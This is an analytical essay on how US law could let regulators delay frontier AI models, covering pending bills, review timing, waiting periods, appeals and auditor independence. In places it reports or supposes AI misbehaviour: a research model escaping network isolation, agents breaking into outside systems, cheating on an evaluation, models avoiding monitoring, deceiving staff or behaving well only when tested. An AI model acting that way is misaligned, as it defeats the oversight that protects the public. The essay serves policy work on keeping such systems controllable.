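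The October draft would make intervention harder. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The reported list omits automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

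If the draft had been law in June, the department would have had to persuade a judge that a way around Fable 5's filters put more than 50 people or $1 billion at imminent risk. Anthropic said the bypass exposed only minor vulnerabilities, so the department might well have lost. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

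Six weeks later, Amodei asked for considerably more. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his November essay, describes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and risk assessments that also cover training and internal use. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, so they could warn a regulator of a problem before the developer wrote a report about it. Amodei also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a stronger model to help build its successors.

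His last principle would let the government block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Unlike the October draft, it would not require officials to predict a particular disaster. The essay leaves legislators to decide where the limits lie and how good the safeguards must be.

Bullock liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its plan. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he points out that the only federal bill the company had supported, the October draft, did not try to do what the essay describes. Amodei has said that he will make passing as much of his plan as possible one of his top priorities. TheZvi worries that companies could comply with the rules on risk reports without revealing much. Anthropic already has one framework for California's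 law and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which TheZvi takes to be the real one.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's policy blueprint would require testing but leave the release decision to the developer. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The blueprint does not make clear what should happen if CAISI finds a model too dangerous to release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model without waiting for the evaluation.

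After reviewing the blueprint clause by clause, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the test would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If developers released ten covered models in a year and CAISI could finish only four evaluations, six models would launch without a completed test. This is a realistic worry because CAISI's budget is small.

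Khan also found that some of the required tests do not exist. Researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and CAISI would develop the methods together with the companies it would be evaluating. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", though its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Agreeing on a definition could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of which incidents companies must report was still not settled.

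OpenAI's approach is defensible while the science is this weak. CAISI could tell a developer about a doubtful result without having to defend an order in court, and a mistaken warning would harm the developer less than a mistaken ban. OpenAI also accepts that developers should be liable for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for those that follow the rules, so a developer that ignored CAISI's warning and caused a disaster would probably face CAISI's report at trial. Khan thinks the other duties would get their force from this liability, but the blueprint states it only as a principle. Courts would also impose it only after a disaster, too late to protect the victims of the first one.

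### The bills in Congress

In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, released a much broader 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require AI companies with revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Companies could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would get $300 million over three years, about ten times its present annual budget. In July, the two members turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

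The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the limits on the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

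Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would also let the Secretary limit a restriction to particular users, purposes or means of access. If a flaw affected hacking requests, for example, the Secretary could block those requests and leave other uses unrestricted.

According to Trahan's summary, this power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but they could still use them for others, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. It would often be easy to describe the same danger in those terms.

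The bill sets a high threshold for government action. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, but the government could intervene only if it expected a disaster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* presents this restraint as a strength, because specialists would do the regular assessments and the department would step in only for the gravest risks. The drawback is that the government could not intervene when a model is clearly getting harder to control but nobody can say that a catastrophe is coming.

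Developers could use another gap in the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes dangerous information that is available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If a model helped untrained people with a laboratory task, its developer could argue that a textbook contained the same information. The government would then have to show that the model added something, such as answering a novice's questions when an experiment went wrong.

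The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would bar a developer from deploying a covered model unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and supplied the information the department asked for, which could include code, training data and model weights. The programme would test for dangers including loss of control and use by adversaries. The bill sets no standard for passing, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly. The department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress within about a year.

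Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. The first part of the definition would need more detail, since today's models already exceed people at some cognitive tasks and fall short at others. The second part would require someone to judge whether a system could dominate humans before it had done so. Officials would therefore still have to assess a model under a ban, though they would not have to weigh its benefits against its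 risks.

None of these bills has passed, and this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers much harder. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to favour light rules.

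Some narrower measures may have better prospects. Wiblin sees signs of support in both parties for whistleblower protections, incident reports to Congress, and "kill switches". The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. That would make a recall easier to carry out, though someone would still need the authority to order it.

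### Could a state still block a model?

Federal preemption is the power of Congress to override state law. No state can now block a frontier release over catastrophic risk, but a broad federal law could stop any state from giving itself that power. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act as the third attempt in Congress at preemption.

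That draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but would let them regulate how people use or deploy the models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, would be hard to classify because it concerns deployment, but a developer might have to train the model differently to comply.

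The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary does not list a ban on releases among these subjects, so a state might argue that it could still pass one. A developer would probably reply that no court could enforce the ban without demanding tests and audits that states could no longer require. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating whether states may ask a judge to stop a release.

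OpenAI's request goes further, because it would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Combined with a federal evaluator that cannot block releases, this would leave neither level of government with a power designed to stop a dangerous one. Khan also warns of a gap if Congress overrides state laws before CAISI has working tests. The override could take effect immediately, while the tests might take years to develop.

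The best argument for federal control is that letting fifty states block a release could be worse than giving that power to the federal government alone. A state with a large market might in effect set the release date for the whole country, and a developer could face contradictory demands from several states. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists avoiding a patchwork of rules as one of the bill's purposes. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* adds that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and access. These are good reasons to prefer a federal decision, but they do not justify removing state powers while no federal official or agency has the authority to make that decision.

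ARI would let a developer satisfy a state requirement by meeting a federal one that covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. States could otherwise set stricter rules. ARI says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that a federal law should override state laws only if it meets the group's minimum conditions. Anthropic took a similar view in June, but its October draft would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Amodei again wanted federal law to be mainly a floor. The company's position on state vetoes will probably remain unclear until it supports a bill with that wording.

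### Limiting the pace instead of the model

A government could also slow AI development without judging each release. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, offers four ways to do this.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their frontier models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
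- **Quotas for computing power.** Companies would have to devote perhaps 70% of it to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Outside auditors would check.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI to automate AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors with employee-like access would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would require companies to stay below a maximum.

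The project suggests starting with the simplest measures, though it considers the risk limit best in principle. A risk limit would give a company that finds its model deceiving its staff a reason to withdraw the model and fix the problem, whereas a quota would let the company continue as long as it used its computers in the right proportions. But quotas treat every company alike, and a risk limit depends on assessors, whom a government could pressure to punish a company it disliked. Companies would also press the assessors to report low risks.

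For illustration, the project sets the limit at an average risk of about 1% per company per month that AI permanently takes control from humanity. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe after *n* months would be 1 − 0.99<sup>3*n*</sup>, which reaches 40% in about 17 months. The project acknowledges that the limit is enormously high, and notes that the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% limit comes from an invented example in which assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at around 40% if the United States regulates alone while staying ahead of China. The project says it is highly uncertain about the real numbers, so the example shows only how a government might derive a limit.

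### What must a refusal rest on?

Loss of control is the hardest danger to write into a law. Researchers can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen by comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who do not. They have no comparable experiment for whether a model would one day escape its developer's control. A model may behave well in a test because it recognised the test, or misbehave but be unable to do much harm.

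Suppose a developer wants to release a model that tried to avoid monitoring in 2 of 1,000 test runs. Three independent assessors put the chance that the model will cause a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Whether the government can block the release depends on how the law is written.

*A fixed test threshold* might require the government to refuse release if the model tries to avoid monitoring in more than 0.5% of runs. This model scored 0.2% and would pass. Developers would know the rule in advance, and officials could not easily favour one company. But the score rests on only two attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, and the model might be over the limit. More runs would narrow the interval but would not show whether the test measures the danger. Developers could also train their models to pass, and the details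 of scoring can change the result completely, as the scoring of cheating did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*A judgment of unreasonable risk* would let an official consider everything, including the assessors' reasoning and any weaknesses in the company's monitoring. The official would have to decide how to combine the three estimates. Their average is 3.7% and their median is 1%, so one pessimistic assessor can determine whether the model exceeds a limit of, say, 2%. The AI Futures plan would use a weighted average, so the result would depend heavily on which assessors are chosen and how they are weighted. Reasonable officials could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and an official could use a number to disguise a political motive.

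To constrain this judgment, the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give written reasons. If the department has published a method that bears on the finding, the Secretary must also apply it and include the result. Where no method exists, as with loss of control, the Secretary can still act on other evidence. That seems the right way to handle gaps in the science, but it gives the department a reason not to publish a method that might later constrain it.

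The bill's standard would probably still prevent a refusal here, because the Secretary would have to justify a finding of *imminent* catastrophic risk even though one of the three assessors put the chance at one in a thousand. ARI's "substantial evidence" test may be easier to meet than it sounds. In American administrative law, the phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if another reasonable person would not. One careful assessor's report might therefore be enough to show a danger. But ARI also requires the severe harm to be present or imminent, and a 10% chance over a year may not qualify.

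*A duty to prove safety* would reverse the result. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it in the United States. If an AI developer had to show that the yearly risk was below 1%, these estimates would not be good enough, and it would have to delay the release. This duty puts the work on the developer, which has the most information and money, and gives it a commercial reason to fund better safety research. The objection is that the field does not yet have a method for proving that a frontier model is safe, so a strict duty could become an indefinite ban even for a careful developer.

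With evidence this weak, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Most models with uncertain risks will be released if the government must show they are unsafe, and will wait if the developer must show they are safe. Amodei's comparison with aircraft would put the burden on the developer, while his company's October draft would put it on the government.

A law could divide the burden instead. A simple test of capability, such as how long a model can work unaided, would decide when extra duties begin. The test would only need to identify models capable enough for loss of control to be a concern, not measure loss of control itself. Above that level, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Under a similar proposal from ARI, developers' safety frameworks would have to include conditions for stopping, and development or deployment would halt until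 any dispute over the adequacy of a safeguard was resolved. The law would need to specify who can raise a dispute, so that a rival could not delay a launch with a weak complaint.

For loss of control, a government could ask the developer questions whose answers evaluators can check, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, whether and how quickly it can shut down every copy, and whether its staff find out when an agent exceeds its instructions. METR has already tested some of these controls at Anthropic and OpenAI and found vulnerabilities. A refusal based on a gap in monitoring would be much easier to defend in court than one based on a 3.7% chance of disaster, and the developer would know what to fix.

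Working controls do not prove that a model is safe, because a sufficiently capable model might get around all of them. In the essay that Common Dreams cites, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because scientists cannot reliably predict what a model may do, and that companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. They may be right about the most capable future systems. But if a developer cannot yet reliably monitor a model or shut it down, a regulator would have good grounds to delay its release without predicting its behaviour.

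## When should a review begin, and what happens when its time runs out?

Weak monitoring is a danger from the day a company's staff start using a model, which can be months before its release. A law that lets a regulator delay a model therefore has to specify when the review begins. It also has to specify what the developer may do if the regulator hasn't finished by the review deadline.

### Risks before a launch

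Outside reviews have mostly come shortly before a public release. METR argued in January 2025 that this timing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. A frontier model, however, can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue unintended goals by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. METR pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens need strong security long before anyone uses their results. It recommended that AI companies at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

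Some of these fears have since proved justified, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model that OpenAI was still training got past the company's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A review at launch would have come too late to keep the model off the internet.

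Companies can also use an unreleased model to speed up work on its successor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that holding models back for longer safety tests would not slow capability growth, because the companies would keep building. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months. If a regulator first saw a model at the end of those months, the company might already have a better one.

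### Before training, internal use or release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, in which the company trains and tests models in isolated environments, followed by internal deployment and then external deployment. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. A law could require outside reviews at similar points, though reviewers would have different things to examine at each.

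| Review before | What reviewers can examine | What a delay could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security, isolation, and forecasts of the model's abilities | Theft of the new weights; escapes during training | There is no model to test |
| Internal deployment | A working model and the company's monitoring | Misuse by staff; rogue agents; faster AI research | Staff have to use the model in order to test it |
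| Release | A nearly final model with its filters | Misuse by customers; irreversible publication of weights | The company has already run the internal risks |

An evaluator that refused approval before training would have to rely largely on a forecast, which the developer could easily dispute. Security is an exception, because even before a model's weights exist, an evaluator can check how well the company would protect them. A review before training could therefore cover little more than security and isolation.

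Delaying training may also gain less time than it seems. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project considers Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by six weeks while its other research continued. He estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher.

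Internal deployment is probably the best time for the main review, because the model exists but few people have used it. A 24-hour review, like Anthropic's of Mythos Preview, would give an outsider time to read the company's results but not to run many tests. Amodei's November principles also call for risk assessments at this stage, so at least one leading developer accepts that a review at launch is not enough.

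Evaluators would still need to do a shorter check before release, because they can't fully test the filters that customers will face until the developer has built them. This check should be much longer if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei has also proposed delaying the use of new models in AI research rather than their release to customers. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. As worded, the proposal would let the company sell the model and use it for other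 work in the meantime.

The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. In a passage quoted by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that limit the reaction in a nuclear plant. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

A 60-day wait would set research back by less than 60 days, because staff would carry on with the previous model. Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and two and a half times as fast with the new one. In 60 days, the company makes 120 days' worth of unaided progress with the old model, but would have made 150 with the new one. Once it can use the new model, it needs 12 days to make up the missing 30. A wait of *W* days sets research back by *W* × (1 − *a*/*b*) days, where *a* is the speed of research with the old model and *b* the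 speed with the new one. If the new model made research four times as fast, the same 60-day wait would set it back by 30 days. The setback is largest when a model is a large advance on the last, which is also when evaluators most need extra time.

The losses add up over several generations of models. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. These estimates come from the same model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, so they do not confirm one another, and Lifland calls his own estimates highly uncertain.

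Häggström calculates a similarly small figure for Anthropic's version more simply. If all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, and six more generations of models separated us from a system that nobody could stop, the waits would add only 84 days. On the same generous assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

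The wait may be more valuable as time for testing. Sixty days is at least four times the 10 to 14 days' notice that evaluators usually get before a release. But the extra time would help them only if they had access from the first day and someone could extend the wait based on their findings. Otherwise the company could discover on day 30 that its model deceives its staff and still start using it on day 61 to develop the next model.

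### What counts as a much stronger model?

Amodei's wording doesn't specify how much stronger a model has to be before the wait applies. Benchmark results are the obvious measure, but they can depend on small choices, such as how METR counted cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits on new models based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The same measure could decide which models have to wait. Pachocki acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could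 manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

No single measure seems good enough, so an auditor would probably have to combine several and use some judgment. Whether a model has to wait also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a gain of more than 10% triggers the wait, and a developer makes ten successive gains of 5%. If the law compares each version with the one before, none of them has to wait, although the last is 63% better than the original. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second gain would then trigger a new wait. The proposal would exempt weak models and penalize a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption.

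### How a company could avoid the wait

Under annawang's proposal, the wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. This would prevent a company from starting the wait with a weak early snapshot and swapping in a stronger one later. During the wait, which would last 10 days at first and perhaps eventually 90, staff could use the registered snapshot only for safety testing. Training could continue. Annawang argues that blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer snapshots and would let improved training methods accumulate.

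A company could still register a new snapshot every few days. After the first wait, it would have a steady supply of models, each 10 days old. Its work would lag by 10 days instead of stopping for each review, but evaluators would still have those 10 days with each snapshot before anyone used it for other work.

Amodei's version is easier to avoid because it depends on why someone is using the model. An engineer could have the new model improve software that serves customers, then run the same software in training. A company could also describe a project as safety research when its main effect is to make models more capable. Or it might have the new model write training data for an older one, then use the improved older model for research. Auditors could look for such cases in the company's logs, but the logs may have gaps like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. A ban on all internal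 use except testing would be simpler to enforce, though it would burden the company more.

A cap on the share of computing power that companies may spend on making models more capable would not require identifying stronger models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such caps about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of a lag come later.

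### Release by default or refusal by default

Suppose a regulator has 45 days to review a model, and by the last day it has finished testing for hacking but not for biological weapons. If the default is release, the developer can launch on day 46, but if the default is refusal, the developer has to wait until the regulator decides.

Under release by default, the regulator has to find a problem before time runs out or let the model be released. This protects developers from a slow or hostile agency and forces officials to concentrate on the most worrying models. But it also gives developers a reason to submit incomplete documents and answer questions slowly, because delay helps them. Congress could weaken the review without changing the law by giving the regulator too few staff. OpenAI's blueprint uses this default and has the same weakness.

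If a model is refused by default when time runs out, the incentives reverse. The developer wants to answer quickly and may offer better access than the law requires. But the regulator can block a model by doing nothing, without giving reasons that a court could examine. An official may lose their job for approving a dangerous model, while few people will notice the benefits lost if a safe one waits another month. An open-ended delay would also hurt a company with one product more than it would hurt Google.

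A law could use different defaults for different steps, as American drug law does. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. For AI, release by default is easier to defend when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. Refusal by default makes more sense for published weights, and for any model whose early tests revealed a serious danger.

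### Merger review

American merger law lets companies proceed by default when the review period ends, but regulators can extend that period. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then, in most cases, wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they may merge. Either agency can extend the wait by issuing a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must then wait until they have substantially complied, and usually another 30 days after that. If the agency still objects, it must persuade a court to stop the merger.

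In fiscal year 2023, companies reported 1,805 deals and the agencies issued 37 second requests, or about 2%. Issuing so few lets a small staff spend most of its time on the difficult cases. The agencies can end the first wait early when a deal looks harmless. A buyer that thinks officials need a little more time can withdraw its notice and refile, which gives them another 30 days and may avoid a second request.

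An AI regulator could likewise give every covered model a short first review and keep a longer one for models with troubling results. It should plan for more than 2% of them to need the longer review, because a handful of companies build frontier models and most new models might deserve a close look. Mistakes would also be harder to correct than in merger review, because no court can retrieve published weights, whereas the agencies can challenge a merger years after it happens and a court can order the company to sell what it bought.

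Companies often need months to answer second requests. An agency can prolong the delay by asking for too much, and a company can prolong it by answering slowly and then blame the agency. An AI law could reduce both problems by stopping the clock only for a written request that names the missing item, and resuming it when the developer delivers. For example, a 45-day review that began on 1 March would normally end on 15 April. If the evaluator asked on 20 March for a version of the model without filters, and the developer supplied it on 4 April, the review would end on 30 April. A regulator that wanted delay could still ask for material it did not need, so the law should also limit the number of such requests or let the developer challenge them.

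### Drug-review deadlines

A regulator that refuses by default can still face time pressure. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and the agency agreed to faster reviews in return. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that a 1997 revision shortened the standard review to 10 months and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs. The agency promised to decide 90% of applications on time. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law required the FDA to meet the deadlines, yet average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

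In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard published a study of the FDA's review deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the agency approved many drugs "right up against the deadline". According to the trade publication MM+M, the researchers first reported that 14% of the 97 drugs approved since 1993 in the two months before a deadline later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others.

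FDA staff replied in the journal that the study contained errors and that the agency's own data did not support its conclusion. The researchers corrected their data and reported that the link remained. The first figures should still be read with caution, because they represent about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other, and moving a few drugs between groups would change the comparison considerably. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, again found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems after approval.

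The deadlines may not have caused the problems. Reviewers might take longest over the drugs with the most worrying data, and those drugs would cause more trouble under any timetable. The comparison reported in *News briefs* gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In the first-published results, drugs approved at the deadline did worse than both drugs approved faster and drugs that missed the deadline, even though the ones that missed it were presumably hard cases too.

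The researchers proposed relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. An AI regulator would still need some deadlines, because a delay of a few months can determine which company leads. But it could have a limited right to extend a review when it can name the unfinished test. Similarly, the FDA can add three months to a review if a company submits major new data partway through. If the AI regulator has too few testers, though, extensions will only postpone the rush to finish reviews.

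### Partial releases and emergency stops

A regulator that has finished only some of its tests could allow a limited release. The developer could release the model with answers about biology switched off, or offer it only to a hundred vetted organisations and log their use. If no serious problem appeared in the logs after a month, the regulator could let the developer offer the model to more customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models in stages like these.

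Staged release also gives evaluators evidence from real use, which tests before launch cannot provide. But the first customers get an advantage over their competitors, so whoever chooses them has considerable commercial power. Weights cannot be published in stages, because any early recipient could share them with everyone else.

Some dangers will appear only after a review has ended, so a regulator also needs a way to stop a model quickly. Companies can build systems that make such an order easy to obey. ITHome reports that OpenAI's "control room" can stop further output from models in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. Officials will seldom be able to judge the evidence that fast, so an emergency order should last only days or weeks unless they justify it in writing, much as under the FRONTIER Act.

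An emergency can also be a reason to shorten a wait. If a rogue model were already causing damage, a newer model might be the best way to stop it. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could let the developer use one named snapshot early, but only to respond to that incident. A public body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

### Appeals and the end of a delay

A six-month court appeal is worth little to a developer only a few months ahead of its rivals, because the developer could win and still lose its lead. A panel with technical expertise could rule within two weeks, and the developer could then go to court if it lost. The developer should not release the model during the appeal if the release would be irreversible. In other cases, the panel could allow a limited release while it considered the evidence.

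The developer also needs to know what would end the delay. When the FDA turns down a drug application, it sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can correct them and apply again. The agency then aims to review the new application within two or six months, depending on how much has changed. An order to delay an AI model could be just as specific. If testers had bypassed a filter on hacking requests, for instance, the order might last until two outside teams had each spent 40 hours trying to bypass the replacement filter and failed. "Show that the model is safe" would be a much worse condition, because neither the developer nor the regulator would know when the developer had met it.

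A narrow condition carries the opposite risk, that the developer will fix only what the test measures. The retest should therefore use new prompts, and evaluators should check that the repair has not caused a fault elsewhere. These checks might take a week for a filter but much longer for a model that deceives its users, because it may have learned to behave well when it recognises a test.

The developer might also abandon the delayed model and submit another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after holding it back, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. If a regulator had ordered that delay and the condition for release had applied only to the named model, OpenAI could have retrained the model slightly, renumbered it and started again. The condition should instead apply to the fault,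 so that any successor must pass the same retest before release.

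## What keeps the holder of a veto independent, and makes developers obey?

A retest can delay the release of a renumbered model only if evaluators can report a failure without losing their access, income or next job. The developer must also stand to lose more by ignoring the result than by waiting. Neither condition holds reliably today, because developers choose their evaluators, sometimes pay them, can end their access and may later hire their staff.

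### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to keep private auditors honest comes from Gujarat, in western India. From 1996 the state required each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking the measurements properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

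Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
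3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, often with a reading just under it that would attract little attention. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most.

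Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they told the truth more often when the plant could not dismiss them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They thought the changes depended on one another, since a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. The plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, in serious cases by having their electricity cut off, and honest reports might have changed much less without that power.

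### What would carry over to AI

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a compulsory levy, and a public body would use it to pay evaluators a fixed fee. A frontier developer could easily afford even the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is stricter about funding the standards that define "safe" and "tested", and calls for only neutral, non-industry money.

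A levy on companies does not keep a regulator independent if the companies can choose which regulator receives it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and some of those banks could switch to another regulator. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. The office supervised the bank leniently until it failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

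Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing much the same job. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and many of them specialise. An evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems, so a new draw every few months would waste much of its work. But even if only three organisations could competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, drawing one at random would stop the developer from picking the friendliest.

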